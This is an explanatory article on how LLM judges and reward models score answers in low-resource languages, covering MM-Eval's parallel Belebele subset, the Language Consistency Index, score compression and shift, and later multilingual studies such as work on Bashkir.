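# Middle-ground scores from LLM evaluators in low-resource languages

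## LLM evaluators and what a score in the middle can mean

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. People use LLMs to answer questions, translate, summarise and write code. Having people check the answers is slow and expensive, and most requests have no single right answer that a simple program could look for. Developers and researchers therefore also use LLMs as graders, with one model scoring an answer that another has written.

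Most research on how far these graders can be trusted concerns English. *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested graders in many languages and reported that, in languages with little training text, good answers tend to get scores that are too low and bad answers scores that are too high, so the averages move toward the middle of the scale. Whether that matters for a particular use depends on the kind of grader, how its scores are used, and what "the middle" means.

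### Judges and reward models

"LLM evaluator" is the general name for these graders. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) divides them into prompted judges and trained reward models.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade a text. The prompt contains the user's request, the answer to be graded, and often a rubric (a description of what each grade means) or a reference answer for comparison. The judge replies with a grade, usually a whole number on a fixed scale such as 1 to 5, and can also give reasons. Most judges are general-purpose models like those that write the answers, but a few, such as the openly available Prometheus models, have had extra training in grading.

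Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". In their English-language tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of published uses, lists this perceived agreement with people as one reason the method spread, and adds that researchers have often confirmed it in only a few languages.

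A reward model always comes out of special training. Its developers start from pairs of answers to the same request, with a label for the better one, and adjust a language model until it gives the better answer the higher number. In the common Bradley–Terry method, the two scores yield a predicted probability that the better answer wins:

P(better answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of better − score of worse))

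Training raises this probability across all the pairs. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Each score is a continuous number with no fixed range. Zhou and colleagues report scores of −4.51 and +3.57, for example, which can be interpreted only by comparing them with other scores from the same model.

A judge's scale from 1 to 5 has a midpoint of 3, but a reward model's scores have no midpoint. If they "converge", that can only mean that good and bad answers get more similar scores.

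### Scoring one answer or comparing two

An evaluator grades pointwise when it scores one answer in isolation, and pairwise when it compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Reward models normally produce pointwise scores. Judges can do either, depending on the prompt.

Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between pairwise comparison and pointwise grading. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs for each question and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise grading needs one score per answer, but it may miss small differences between two answers, and the scores are likely to change if a different model is used as the judge. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on solutions written by students, points out that some tasks, such as grading against a rubric, still need pointwise scores because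 the number itself has to mean something.

To test an evaluator, researchers assemble pairs of responses, each with a chosen response known to be better and a rejected response known to be worse. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the evaluator scores the chosen response above the rejected one, and guessing gets 50%. The term can be confusing because the evaluator may well have scored each response pointwise, without seeing the other. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, not their size.

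Evaluators have several uses. In benchmarking, a judge grades answers from several models, and the average scores decide the ranking. In training, a reward model scores a language model's answers, and the language model learns from those scores. This training signal can have a large effect. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected people's rankings of model outputs and used them to train GPT-3 further by reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring answers more likely. People preferred the answers of a resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

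An evaluator can also choose among finished answers. In "best-of-N" selection, a model writes N answers to one question and the evaluator picks the one it scores highest. Son and colleagues did this with 32 answers per question on competition mathematics. In filtering, a system keeps an answer only if its score clears a threshold. Safety filters often work this way, and *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that gates each step of a process as it runs.

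Best-of-N only requires the evaluator to rank the answers to one question correctly, and those answers will normally be in one language. Using a single threshold for all languages, however, requires a 4 in Amharic to mean the same as a 4 in English.

### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training language models. Researchers usually measure this by the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Son and colleagues count a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource if it makes up more than 0.1%, and low-resource otherwise.

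A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its resource category. Lai, Ngo and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Beyond English*, list the share of the data in each of 37 languages. English had about 46%. Hindi, with some 600 million speakers, had 0.16% and counts as medium-resource, while Bengali, with 272 million, had 0.093%, just under the medium-resource cutoff. They classify languages below 0.01%, including Swahili and Punjabi, as extremely low-resource. MM-Eval's rule puts these two in the same category as Bengali, although Bengali had more than ten times as much text as either.

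The Common Crawl archive also changes over time. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, applied the cut-offs of 1% and 0.1% to figures from November 2024, which classified Indonesian as high-resource and Bengali as medium-resource. They also say that Qwen3, a model from a Chinese developer, was probably trained on more Chinese than the Common Crawl figure suggests, which is a reason to treat web share as a rough proxy.

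Other researchers classify languages by different criteria. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, sorted languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, by how much labelled data (text annotated for a task) and unlabelled data they have. Class 0 has 2,191 languages and class 5 only seven. The 2026 survey of LLM judges treats classes 0 to 3 as low-resource, and class 3 includes Indonesian, Ukrainian and Hebrew. Indonesian is therefore low-resource in the survey, medium-resource in the table of Lai and colleagues and high-resource for Yoo and colleagues. *MaXIFE* (2025), a test of instruction following in 23 languages, uses a composite of speaker numbers, digital infrastructure, available technology and how well data from related languages carries over. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, reviewed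 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found limited consensus on what it covers.

Two studies of "low-resource languages" may have almost no languages in common, and that alone may explain a disagreement between them. It therefore helps to check which languages a study covers before relying on the label.

### Shift, compression and error

A small equation helps to keep apart several things that can go wrong with a score. Suppose that each answer has a true quality, the verdict of a careful and fluent reader. Let it be 0 for a middling answer, positive for a better one and negative for a worse one, in points of the grading scale. Then write:

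score = a + b × quality + error

Here a is the average score of a middling answer, b is the number of points the score rises when quality rises by one point, and the error is the remaining variation, which is unrelated to quality and averages zero. The values of a and b and the typical size of the error depend on the language. The equation is an explanatory device and does not describe how any evaluator computes its scores.

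Leaving error aside, an evaluator might score the same good answer (quality +1) and bad answer (quality −1) in four languages as follows.

| Language | a | b | Good answer | Bad answer | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference language | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Higher a | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Smaller b | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Higher a, smaller b | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A change in *a* is a language shift, in which all scores in one language are higher or lower than in another for the same content. Zhou and colleagues compare it to restaurant ratings. On the Japanese site Tabelog, 3.5 stars often indicates an excellent restaurant, while 4.5 stars on Google Maps in the United States is ordinary, yet the two sites could rank the same restaurants in the same order.

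Score compression means a smaller b. It shows up as a smaller score gap, which is the mean score of the chosen responses minus the mean score of the rejected ones. Since a appears in both means, it cancels, and the gap equals b times the difference in quality. With parallel data (the same content in several languages), the difference in quality is the same in every language if the translations are sound, so the ratio of two languages' gaps equals the ratio of their values of b.

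In the bottom row of the table, the good answer keeps its 4 and only the bad answer's score changes. Someone who scored only good answers in that language would miss the change, while someone who scored only bad ones would see generous grading and could easily mistake it for a plain shift. Separating a from b requires answers of known and different quality in each language.

Larger error is unreliability, and it affects pairwise accuracy in the same way as compression does. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and if the two answers differ in quality by d, then:

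pairwise accuracy = Φ(b × d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the quantity in brackets into a probability. With d = 2, b = 1 and σ = 0.5 the accuracy is 99.8%. Halve b and it falls to 92%. Leave b alone and double σ, and it also falls to 92%. Halve both and it is back at 99.8%, although the score gap is now half of what it was. A language shift does not enter the formula at all.

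The equation fits a judge less well near the ends of its scale. If the top score is 5, errors can only lower the score of a perfect answer, and at the bottom they can only raise the score of a worthless one. Large errors alone can therefore shrink the score gap between the two.

### What a mean of 3 leaves open

Suppose two judges each grade the same six excellent answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Judge A gives 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Judge B gives 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5. Both means are 3. If each judge gives the same scores to six terrible answers, both have a score gap of zero, so b = 0 in the equation for both. But judge A gives every answer the same score, while judge B's scores vary widely for reasons unrelated to quality. This difference is obvious from the individual scores but doesn't show in the averages.

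Less extreme cases are probably closer to what users will see. Suppose judge C scores four good answers 4, 4, 4, 4 and four bad ones 2, 2, 2, 2, while judge D scores the good ones 5, 5, 5, 1 and the bad ones 1, 1, 1, 5. Both judges average 4 for the good answers and 2 for the bad ones, a gap of 2, whereas a judge that used the full scale correctly would have a gap of 4. Judge C scores every good answer above every bad one, so stretching its scores away from 3 would correct them. Stretching can't correct judge D's scores, because one answer in four is at the wrong end of the scale.

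Midpoint clustering means that many individual scores lie at or near the middle of the scale. Judge A shows it in a pure form. Judge D shows no clustering, although its means have moved as far toward the middle as judge C's. Clustering can also occur without compression between languages, if a judge defaults to 3 equally often in all of them. A mean of 3 across good and bad answers doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. If half the answers are good and half are bad, a perfect judge that gives the good ones 5 and the bad ones 1 will also have a mean of 3.

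Son and colleagues use the phrase "middle-ground scores" for low-resource languages, based on a plot that shows the average scores of chosen and rejected responses in each language. These averages can establish compression, but showing that scores cluster at the midpoint would require the individual scores. The number of times the judge gave a 3 would have to be counted separately for chosen and rejected responses, then compared with the count for the same content in a high-resource language.

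## How the pattern was first measured

MM-Eval is a benchmark for LLM evaluators. Son and colleagues released it in October 2024 and revised it in 2025, and the evaluators tested in both versions date from 2024 or earlier. Most of the benchmark measures pairwise accuracy in 18 languages. The claim about middle-ground scores comes from a separate subset in 122 languages, which keeps the content the same across languages and compares the scores.

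### The same reading tests in 122 languages

This parallel subset reuses Belebele, a collection of multiple-choice reading questions that people translated into 122 languages. Each item has a short passage, a question about it and four possible answers. In MM-Eval, a user asks for an example of a reading comprehension test, and the evaluator grades a response. The chosen response is an original Belebele item. To make the rejected responses, Son and colleagues shuffled passages, questions and answer options between items. One rejected response has a passage about courier companies, a question about which group started a period of colonisation, and "photographing wildflowers" as the correct answer.

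There are 50 items per language, or 6,100 pairs in all. The shuffling used the same random seed for every language, so evaluators saw the same valid tests and the same broken ones in Amharic as in English. The evaluators wrote all their feedback in English, so an English reader can check what an evaluator identified as the subject of a Malayalam text.

The task is deliberately easy, to separate the effect of the language from the difficulty of the task. Anyone who can read the language would see within seconds that a question about colonisation doesn't belong with a passage about couriers. A judge that gives that response a 3 is more likely to have misunderstood the text than to have applied a lenient standard. But the subset covers only the two extremes of quality, so it can't show how an evaluator would score a fairly good answer and a slightly better one, which is the comparison many users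 need. The extremes also sit at the ends of the judge's scale, where errors can only move scores inward, so unreliable scoring alone can shrink the gap between them.

Son and colleagues plotted the mean scores of chosen and rejected responses in each language for three evaluators: GPT-4-0125 (the January 2024 version of GPT-4), the open judge Prometheus2-8x7B and a Skywork reward model. With all three, the two averages were closer together in languages with less training text, because chosen responses scored lower and rejected responses scored higher. Hada and colleagues had earlier reported inflated scores, which fits the results for rejected responses but not for chosen ones.

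### The Language Consistency Index

To put a number on the narrowing, Son and colleagues defined the Language Consistency Index (LCI):

LCI = average score gap across all languages / largest score gap in any language

Suppose a judge has score gaps of 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9 in four languages. The average is 2.25, and dividing by 3.6 gives an LCI of 0.625. If all four gaps were equal, the LCI would be 1.

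In the first version of MM-Eval, GPT-4-0125 had an LCI of 0.85, Prometheus2-8x7B 0.59 and the Skywork model 0.56. An LCI of 0.59 means that Prometheus2's average score gap was 59% of the gap in its best language. Because the index is a ratio, the units cancel, so a judge can be compared with a reward model. Raising or lowering all scores in a language by the same amount doesn't change the index, because the score gaps stay the same.

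The division also removes the size of the gap. A judge that gives sound tests an average of 3.2 and broken ones 2.8 in every language has a gap of only 0.4 but a perfect LCI of 1.0. The judge with an LCI of 0.625 has a wider gap even in its worst language, so someone using the index to choose between the two would pick the wrong one.

A single language can also greatly change the LCI, because the largest gap is the denominator. A judge with a gap of 2 in 121 languages and a gap of 4 in the remaining one has an LCI of 0.50, but without that one language it would have an LCI of 1.0. A complete failure in one language, however, barely lowers the LCI. A judge with a gap of 4 in 121 languages and no gap in the last still has an LCI of 0.99.

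Random variation also lowers the index. Suppose a judge's true gap is exactly 3 in every language, but the gaps on single items vary independently across languages with a standard deviation of 1.5. The average over 50 items then has a standard error of about 0.21. The largest of 122 such averages will typically be about 2.6 standard errors too high, or about 3.55. The LCI would then be about 0.85, even though the true gap is the same in every language.

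GPT-4 has the same value. This doesn't mean that its true gaps were equal, because the plot shows the gaps lining up with the amount of training text, and random variation would not cause that. But an LCI of 0.85 isn't necessarily a 15% loss. A better baseline would be the LCI that an evenhanded judge would get on the same number of items and languages.

The index also doesn't depend on which languages have the small gaps. The four gaps in the example give 0.625 whether the 0.9 belongs to Amharic or to English. So the evidence that low-resource languages fare worse is in the plots of the averages, and the LCI only measures how uneven the gaps are overall. Because it is calculated from averages, it also can't show whether individual scores are in the middle of the scale.

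### Invented flaws and invented strengths

The written feedback gives some idea of what the individual scores looked like. Son and colleagues read feedback from Prometheus2-8x7B and found what they call negative and positive hallucinations, in which the judge described flaws or strengths that the text did not have.

Their example of an invented flaw involves a passage about when human ancestors began to walk upright. The question asks for the earliest date at which a species may have walked on two legs, and the chosen response is the correct option, seven million years ago. In English, Prometheus2 called the question clear and relevant and gave the response a 5. For the same content in Malayalam, it described a passage about world population growth and a question about the battery life of a device called a "Spreechie", with answers from 7 to 10 years. It called the parts unrelated and gave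 the response a 1. This description kept a few details from the original, including *Homo erectus* and the number 7, but most of it was made up.

The opposite error occurred with the rejected response about couriers and colonisation. In English, Prometheus2 correctly identified the passage, question and answers as unrelated and gave a score of 1. In Amharic, it gave a 5, describing a passage about library services, a clear question about the cultural activities that libraries offer, and a fitting answer about films and multimedia.

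Neither score is anywhere near the middle. In both cases the judge wrote a confident review of a text that did not exist and then graded that text consistently with the rubric. Still, errors like these pull the averages toward 3. Suppose a judge gives every response either a 5 or a 1, and gets a fraction f of them the wrong way round. Then:

mean of chosen responses = 5 − 4f

mean of rejected responses = 1 + 4f

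score gap = 4 × (1 − 2f)

If the judge inverts one score in ten, the means are 4.6 and 1.4, and if it inverts half, both are 3. If it makes no errors in its best language and has an average error rate of about 20% across all the languages, its LCI is 0.59, the same as Prometheus2's. A judge could therefore produce both the narrowing plot and this LCI without ever giving a 3.

Two examples can't establish how common such inversions were, and Prometheus2 may well have given many 3s too. The explanation also may not apply to the other two evaluators, since GPT-4 had a much higher LCI and the reward model produces no written feedback to examine. But for Prometheus2 at least, the phrase "middle-ground scores" could mislead, because it suggests that the model gives moderate scores when it is uncertain. In the published feedback, it misreads the text and gives an extreme score.

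### Pairwise accuracy in 18 languages

The five core subsets contain 4,981 pairs. Most of the pairs were not translated from an English benchmark, because translation can change which answer is better. Son and colleagues mention a machine translation of one such benchmark into Korean that also translated parts of a line of Python code, breaking the code.

| Subset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Languages | Pairs |
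|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Correct solution to a mathematics problem | Wrong solution to the same problem | 11 | 1,970 |
| Chat | Reply that people ranked higher | Reply that people ranked lower | 7 | 444 |
| Linguistics | Correct answer about alphabetical order, rhymes or homophones | Wrong answer | 6 | 450 |
| Language Hallucination | Answer in one language | The answer with words from other languages mixed in | 7 | 1,203 |
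| Safety | Refusal of a harmful request, with reasons | Harmful answer | 10 | 914 |

The 12 evaluators in the first version averaged 68.9% accuracy. They did worse in low-resource languages on Linguistics and Safety, although there is less evidence for this than for the parallel subset. Only four of the 18 languages are low-resource (Basque, Galician, Swahili and Telugu), and no core subset includes all four.

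Galician is the only low-resource language in the Linguistics subset. GPT-4-0125 scored 92.0% in Galician and 97.3% in English, a difference of four pairs out of the 75 for each language. It scored lower in German, a high-resource language, at 79.3%, so the amount of training text is not the only thing that affects scores on this subset.

The losses on Safety are larger. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in 91.3% of the English pairs, but in only 65.6% of the Swahili pairs and 64.5% of the Basque pairs. Its score in Galician was 86.5%, perhaps because Galician is close to Portuguese and Spanish. GPT-4-0125's score fell from 51.6% in English to 37.6% in Swahili and 33.3% in Basque.

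GPT-4's English result is barely better than guessing. This subset tests whether an evaluator prefers a refusal to a harmful but responsive answer, and some evaluators do not, in any language. The reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, for example, scored 22.8% in English. A low Basque score can therefore reflect an evaluator's preferences as much as its grasp of Basque, and only a comparison with its English score isolates the effect of language.

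The two responses in a Safety pair also differ in fluency. The harmful answers were translated with Google Translate, while GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals directly in each language. Son and colleagues noticed that the refusals were more fluent, and argue that using machine translation does not make the preference for refusals less valid. An evaluator can still get a pair right because the refusal is more fluent.

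The trend reversed on Reasoning. GPT-4-0125 was right on 75.7% of the English pairs, its lowest figure for any of the 11 languages, compared with 84.0% in Swahili and 85.4% in Telugu. The Skywork model also did better in Swahili and Telugu than in English.

The way the pairs were made probably explains this. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote 32 solutions to each problem in each language, and a problem was usable only if it had both a correct and a wrong solution. The problems are translations of one another, but they yielded 222 pairs in Telugu and 115 in English. Presumably Qwen solved many of the English problems every time, which left only the harder ones for the test. Its wrong solutions in Telugu may also have contained cruder mistakes that were easier to spot. If so, the higher accuracy in low-resource languages reflects easier pairs and doesn't contradict the narrowing gaps on the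 parallel subset, where every language has the same items.

Son and colleagues also tested whether starting from a more multilingual model helps. They trained two reward models on the same English preference data, one from Aya23-8B, which officially supports 12 of the 18 languages, and one from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which officially supports only English. The Mistral version scored slightly higher, at 74.2% against 73.0%. The Aya version was better on Reasoning (70.8% against 68.1%) and worse on Language Hallucination (83.7% against 88.8%). Official language support is evidently a poor basis for choosing an evaluator, though comparing two models can't separate the effect of language coverage from that of their other differences.

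### The Best-of-32 validation

A benchmark for evaluators is useful if the evaluators that do well on it also do well in practice. To test whether this holds for MM-Eval, Son and colleagues had five reward models each pick the best of 32 answers to competition mathematics questions. They compared how often each model picked a correct answer with its accuracy on MM-Eval. A straight-line fit to MM-Eval accuracy accounted for about 85% of the variation in Best-of-32 results (R² = 0.848). If there were no relationship, one this strong would appear by chance in fewer than 3 of 100 such comparisons (p = 0.0265). Other benchmarks for evaluators showed a weaker relationship.

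The R² of 0.848 is based on only five reward models, too few for a precise estimate. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, with a standard 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be quite weak or nearly perfect. Adding one more model could change the estimate considerably. The comparison with other benchmarks uses the same few models.

The validation also tests a different property from the one that made MM-Eval notable. Best-of-32 depends only on the order of the scores, so the same answer would win even if all the scores in a language moved closer together. The result gives some support to reward models' accuracy figures on mathematics, but it has no bearing on the LCI, on judges, or on whether scores are comparable across languages.

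### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the parallel subset on models from 2026. Later work has mostly used MM-Eval's accuracy tests. *M-Prometheus* (2025), which introduced a family of open multilingual judges, reported accuracy on the core subsets. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used MM-Eval for accuracy, and used Belebele to test whether judges prefer machine-translated text to human-written text. Zhou and colleagues did compare scores on parallel data, including those of a Skywork model from the revised MM-Eval, but they used different content and 23 languages. They found higher scores in lower-resource languages.

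The most recent evidence on whether LLM judges reach the same verdicts across languages comes from *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026). Three judges were given the same multiple-choice questions in 23 languages and asked whether a proposed answer to each was correct. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 reached the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time, averaged over the other 22 languages, and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B did so 85.7% of the time. Jev, a cheap model that outputs probabilities instead of text, did so 93.4% of the time overall but only 77.5% of the time in Yoruba.

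Most of Jev's errors in low-resource languages were accepting wrong answers that it had rejected in English, while most of Qwen's were rejecting correct answers that it had accepted in English. GPT-6.1 accepted wrong answers that it had rejected in English in only about 1% of all its verdicts in those languages. A yes-or-no verdict has no midpoint, so these results can't show whether GPT-6.1 would compress scores on a scale from 1 to 5. They do make it less likely that the strongest current judges make gross misreadings like those of Prometheus2, but they give no such assurance about cheaper judges.

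## What other studies found

A full test of the pattern in MM-Eval needs good and bad answers with the same content in many languages, including some with very little training text. Each of the later studies has only part of this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* surveyed 33 papers on LLM judges, and only 13 of them include a low-resource language, not counting better-supported ones such as Indonesian and Thai.

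### Inflated scores from GPT-4

The first multilingual test of GPT-4 as a judge found that its scores were too high. In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade about 7,300 texts in English and eight other languages, and three people also rated each text. Three of the criteria used a scale from 0 to 2: how natural the language sounded, how good the content was, and how well the text followed the instructions. GPT-4 gave a 2 in most cases, even where the human raters disagreed or gave lower scores. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, the raters disagreed about 26% of the time, and GPT-4 almost never gave a 0 or a 1 in those cases.

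All nine languages belong to the top two of the six resource classes that Joshi and colleagues defined, so none is low-resource. Most of the texts were good, so a high score was usually right. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of GPT-4's agreement with people came from a tendency to give high scores. GPT-4 may also have favoured its own style, because the texts came from an application that ran on GPT-4.

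A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to testing the score gap. Hada and colleagues shuffled 10% of the words in each text and checked whether GPT-4 lowered its score for natural language. For documents written from a short prompt, the score never fell in Chinese or Japanese, so there was no gap between the original and shuffled texts. Hada and colleagues suggest that flexible word order in these languages may be part of the reason. Both languages have plenty of training text, so a lack of it is probably not a cause.

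### Inconsistent grades for correct answers

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges on parallel data, including GPT-4o and the multilingual model Aya Expanse 32B. The judges graded the reference answers from five datasets that together cover 25 languages. Every answer was correct, so an ideal judge would always have said "correct", or given a 5 on the scale from 1 to 5.

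Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement between several raters, treating a judge's verdicts in each language as those of a separate rater. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They put the average at about 0.3, although the values in their results table average only 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Agreement with English was highest for European languages such as Spanish and German, and especially poor for Telugu. On mathematics answers, the agreement between Llama-3.3-70B's English and Telugu verdicts was 0.002. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency.

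Kappa can be low even when a judge's verdicts usually match across languages, because it measures only agreement beyond chance. If a judge gives nearly every answer the same verdict, its verdicts in two languages will usually match by chance. On one reading dataset, GPT-3.5 called 97.7% of the answers correct and had a kappa of 0.14. Those two figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but its verdicts there matched only about 79% of the time.

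Kappa also can't show whether English or Telugu gets higher grades, only that the grades differ, and Fu and Liu don't report average grades by language. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) still cites Fu and Liu's paper, along with three others, for the claim that pointwise judges tend to score text in low-resource languages lower. Fu and Liu's results don't establish this, so the claim depends on the other three papers, one of which is about detecting toxic language in dialects. The claim is plausible for correct answers, since judging errors can only lower a top score, but that reasoning doesn't apply to bad answers.

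*Fairness or Fluency?* used pairwise comparisons in 15 languages, with seven judges choosing between a correct and a wrong answer to the same multiple-choice question. The judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two did little better than guessing. This could mean that judges respond less to differences in quality in those languages, but larger random errors would lower accuracy in the same way.

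In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested many more low-resource languages. Their 27 languages included 18 African ones, such as Yoruba, Amharic and Wolof. Four open judges produced more than a million scores from 1 to 5, mostly for human-written reference texts. The language's resource level accounted for 0.7% of the variation in scores, the individual language for 4.3%, and the choice of judge for 8.7%.

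The small share for resource level is weak evidence against a language effect. Average scores for question answering and for reference translations were above 4.5, which left little room for scores to differ between languages. Most of these texts were good, as in Fu and Liu's data, so they can't show how evaluators score bad ones.

Mehrabi and colleagues also found that the language of the prompt can raise or lower scores. When they translated the instructions and rubric into the language of the answer, the average score Gemma 3 gave the same answers rose by 0.83 points, while Aya Expanse's fell by 0.32. Two studies can therefore find opposite shifts only because one wrote its prompts in English and the other translated them.

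### Higher scores for rejected responses

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, by Zhou and colleagues, gives the most detailed evidence of a language shift. They used RewardBench, an English collection of chosen and rejected responses, and its professional translations into 22 other languages. Four judges graded responses from 1 to 5, with prompts in the language of the response, and four reward models gave continuous scores. To compare score levels, Zhou and colleagues used only the rejected responses, whose scores vary more and are less crowded at the top of the scale. Each language had about 100 of these in each of four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Reasoning and Safety.

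The table gives the averages for some of the languages. The reward models' scores are standardised, so 0 is a model's overall average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Language | Four judges (1 to 5) | Four reward models (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Persian | 3.50 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 3.46 | −0.14 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
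| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The judges' scores for the same content differed by half a point between Hindi and Italian, the two extremes. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less web text. The Spearman correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81 for these models, and the relationship was weaker for the judges. Indonesian was an exception, as the reward models scored it almost as low as English although it has far less web text.

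Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on the Safety and Chat-Hard responses with two more judges and found a shift in the same direction. The gap between the highest and lowest language averages was about 0.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini. For Qwen3-32B, it was 0.7 points on Chat-Hard and 1.3 on Safety. Correlations with web share ranged from −0.58 to −0.73. Zhou and colleagues call both judges frontier models, but the models date from 2025 and are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so it is unclear whether current judges show the same shift.

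The shift isn't uniform either. M-Prometheus 14B, the only one of the original four judges trained specifically for multilingual grading, gave the rejected Safety responses an average of 2.43 in English but 1.76 in Hebrew and 1.67 in Arabic. On Reasoning, the Gemma-based Skywork reward model scored English responses higher than those in any other language.

Given what Mehrabi and colleagues found, the translated prompts may have contributed to the judges' shift. The prompts can't explain the reward models' shift, because those models received only the request and the response, with no grading instructions.

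A judge that gives higher pointwise scores in one language may not prefer that language in a direct comparison. Aya Expanse 32B gave rejected responses a higher average score in Hindi than in English in all four categories. But in *Fairness or Fluency?*, when the same model had to choose between an English answer and one in another language, it leaned toward the English answer almost every time, even when the question was in the other language.

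### Signs of more than a shift

In Zhou and colleagues' data, the spread of the scores and pairwise accuracy both differ between languages, which would not happen if language only raised or lowered every score by the same amount.

After subtracting each language's average reward score, the study found that the standard deviation was largest in English (5.92) and smallest in Persian (4.69), Turkish (4.70) and Hindi (4.70). The responses are translations of each other, so their quality should vary equally in every language. In the equation score = a + b × quality + error, a smaller standard deviation then means a smaller b, smaller errors or both. The reward models probably don't make smaller errors in Persian than in English. If their errors in Persian are at least as large, b in Persian is at most 79% of its English value (4.69 / 5.92).

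This suggests compression, but only indirectly, because the figures compare bad answers with other bad answers. The link to resource level is also loose, because Zhou and colleagues list Persian, Turkish and Hindi as high-resource and don't give separate figures for 17 of the languages.

Pairwise accuracy varies more than the study's summary suggests. The summary describes it as above 90% and stable across languages, but in the detailed results for Chat and Safety, only one of the eight evaluators averages more than 90%, and the lowest, Aya Expanse, averages 80%. All four reward models were most accurate in English on Safety, and none was more accurate in another language than in English on Chat.

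The largest drop was for the reward model URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B on Chat. It scored the chosen response at least as high as the rejected one in 97% of the English pairs but 56% of the Hebrew pairs. With 100 pairs, 56% is compatible with guessing. Skywork's LLaMA-based model fell from 99% to 74% on the same pairs. If errors follow a bell curve, URM's drop means the ratio of b to the size of the error was about 8% as large in Hebrew as in English.

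Accuracy is less informative for the judges because Zhou and colleagues count ties as correct, and ties are common with whole-number grades. A judge that gave every answer a 3 would have 100% accuracy by this measure and a score gap of zero.

On a fixed scale, a shift in scores can even compress them. Aya Expanse gave the rejected Chat responses an average of 4.42 in English and 4.74 in Ukrainian. The maximum score is 5, so the preferred responses could outscore the rejected ones by an average of at most 0.58 in English and 0.26 in Ukrainian.

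### Judges and native speakers in Bashkir

The closest match to MM-Eval's two-sided pattern comes from a study of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia with little digital text. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) had three open judge models grade 126 Bashkir texts by six language models on a scale from 1 to 5. Three native speakers graded 100 of the texts on the same scale. The table compares the models that the native speakers rated best (YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B) and worst (GPT-2 medium).

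| Criterion | Best model, judges | Best model, speakers | Worst model, judges | Worst model, speakers | Difference, judges | Difference, speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.13 | 1.16 | 0.76 | 1.78 |
| Coherence | 2.39 | 3.09 | 1.89 | 1.22 | 0.50 | 1.87 |
| Language correctness | 2.56 | 3.82 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 0.40 | 2.12 |

The LLM judges scored the worst model's texts too high on every criterion. They scored the best model's texts too low on coherence and language correctness, and about right on grammar. Across all six models and three criteria, the judges' averages ran from 1.89 to 2.89, all below the scale's midpoint of 3, while the native speakers' ran from 1.16 to 3.82.

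The judges' scores also contained random error. Their correlation with native speakers' scores on individual texts was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for language correctness. The last of these was too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The judges even rated the small, older GPT-2 base above YandexGPT on language correctness (2.66 against 2.56), while the native speakers rated YandexGPT much higher (3.82 against 2.33).

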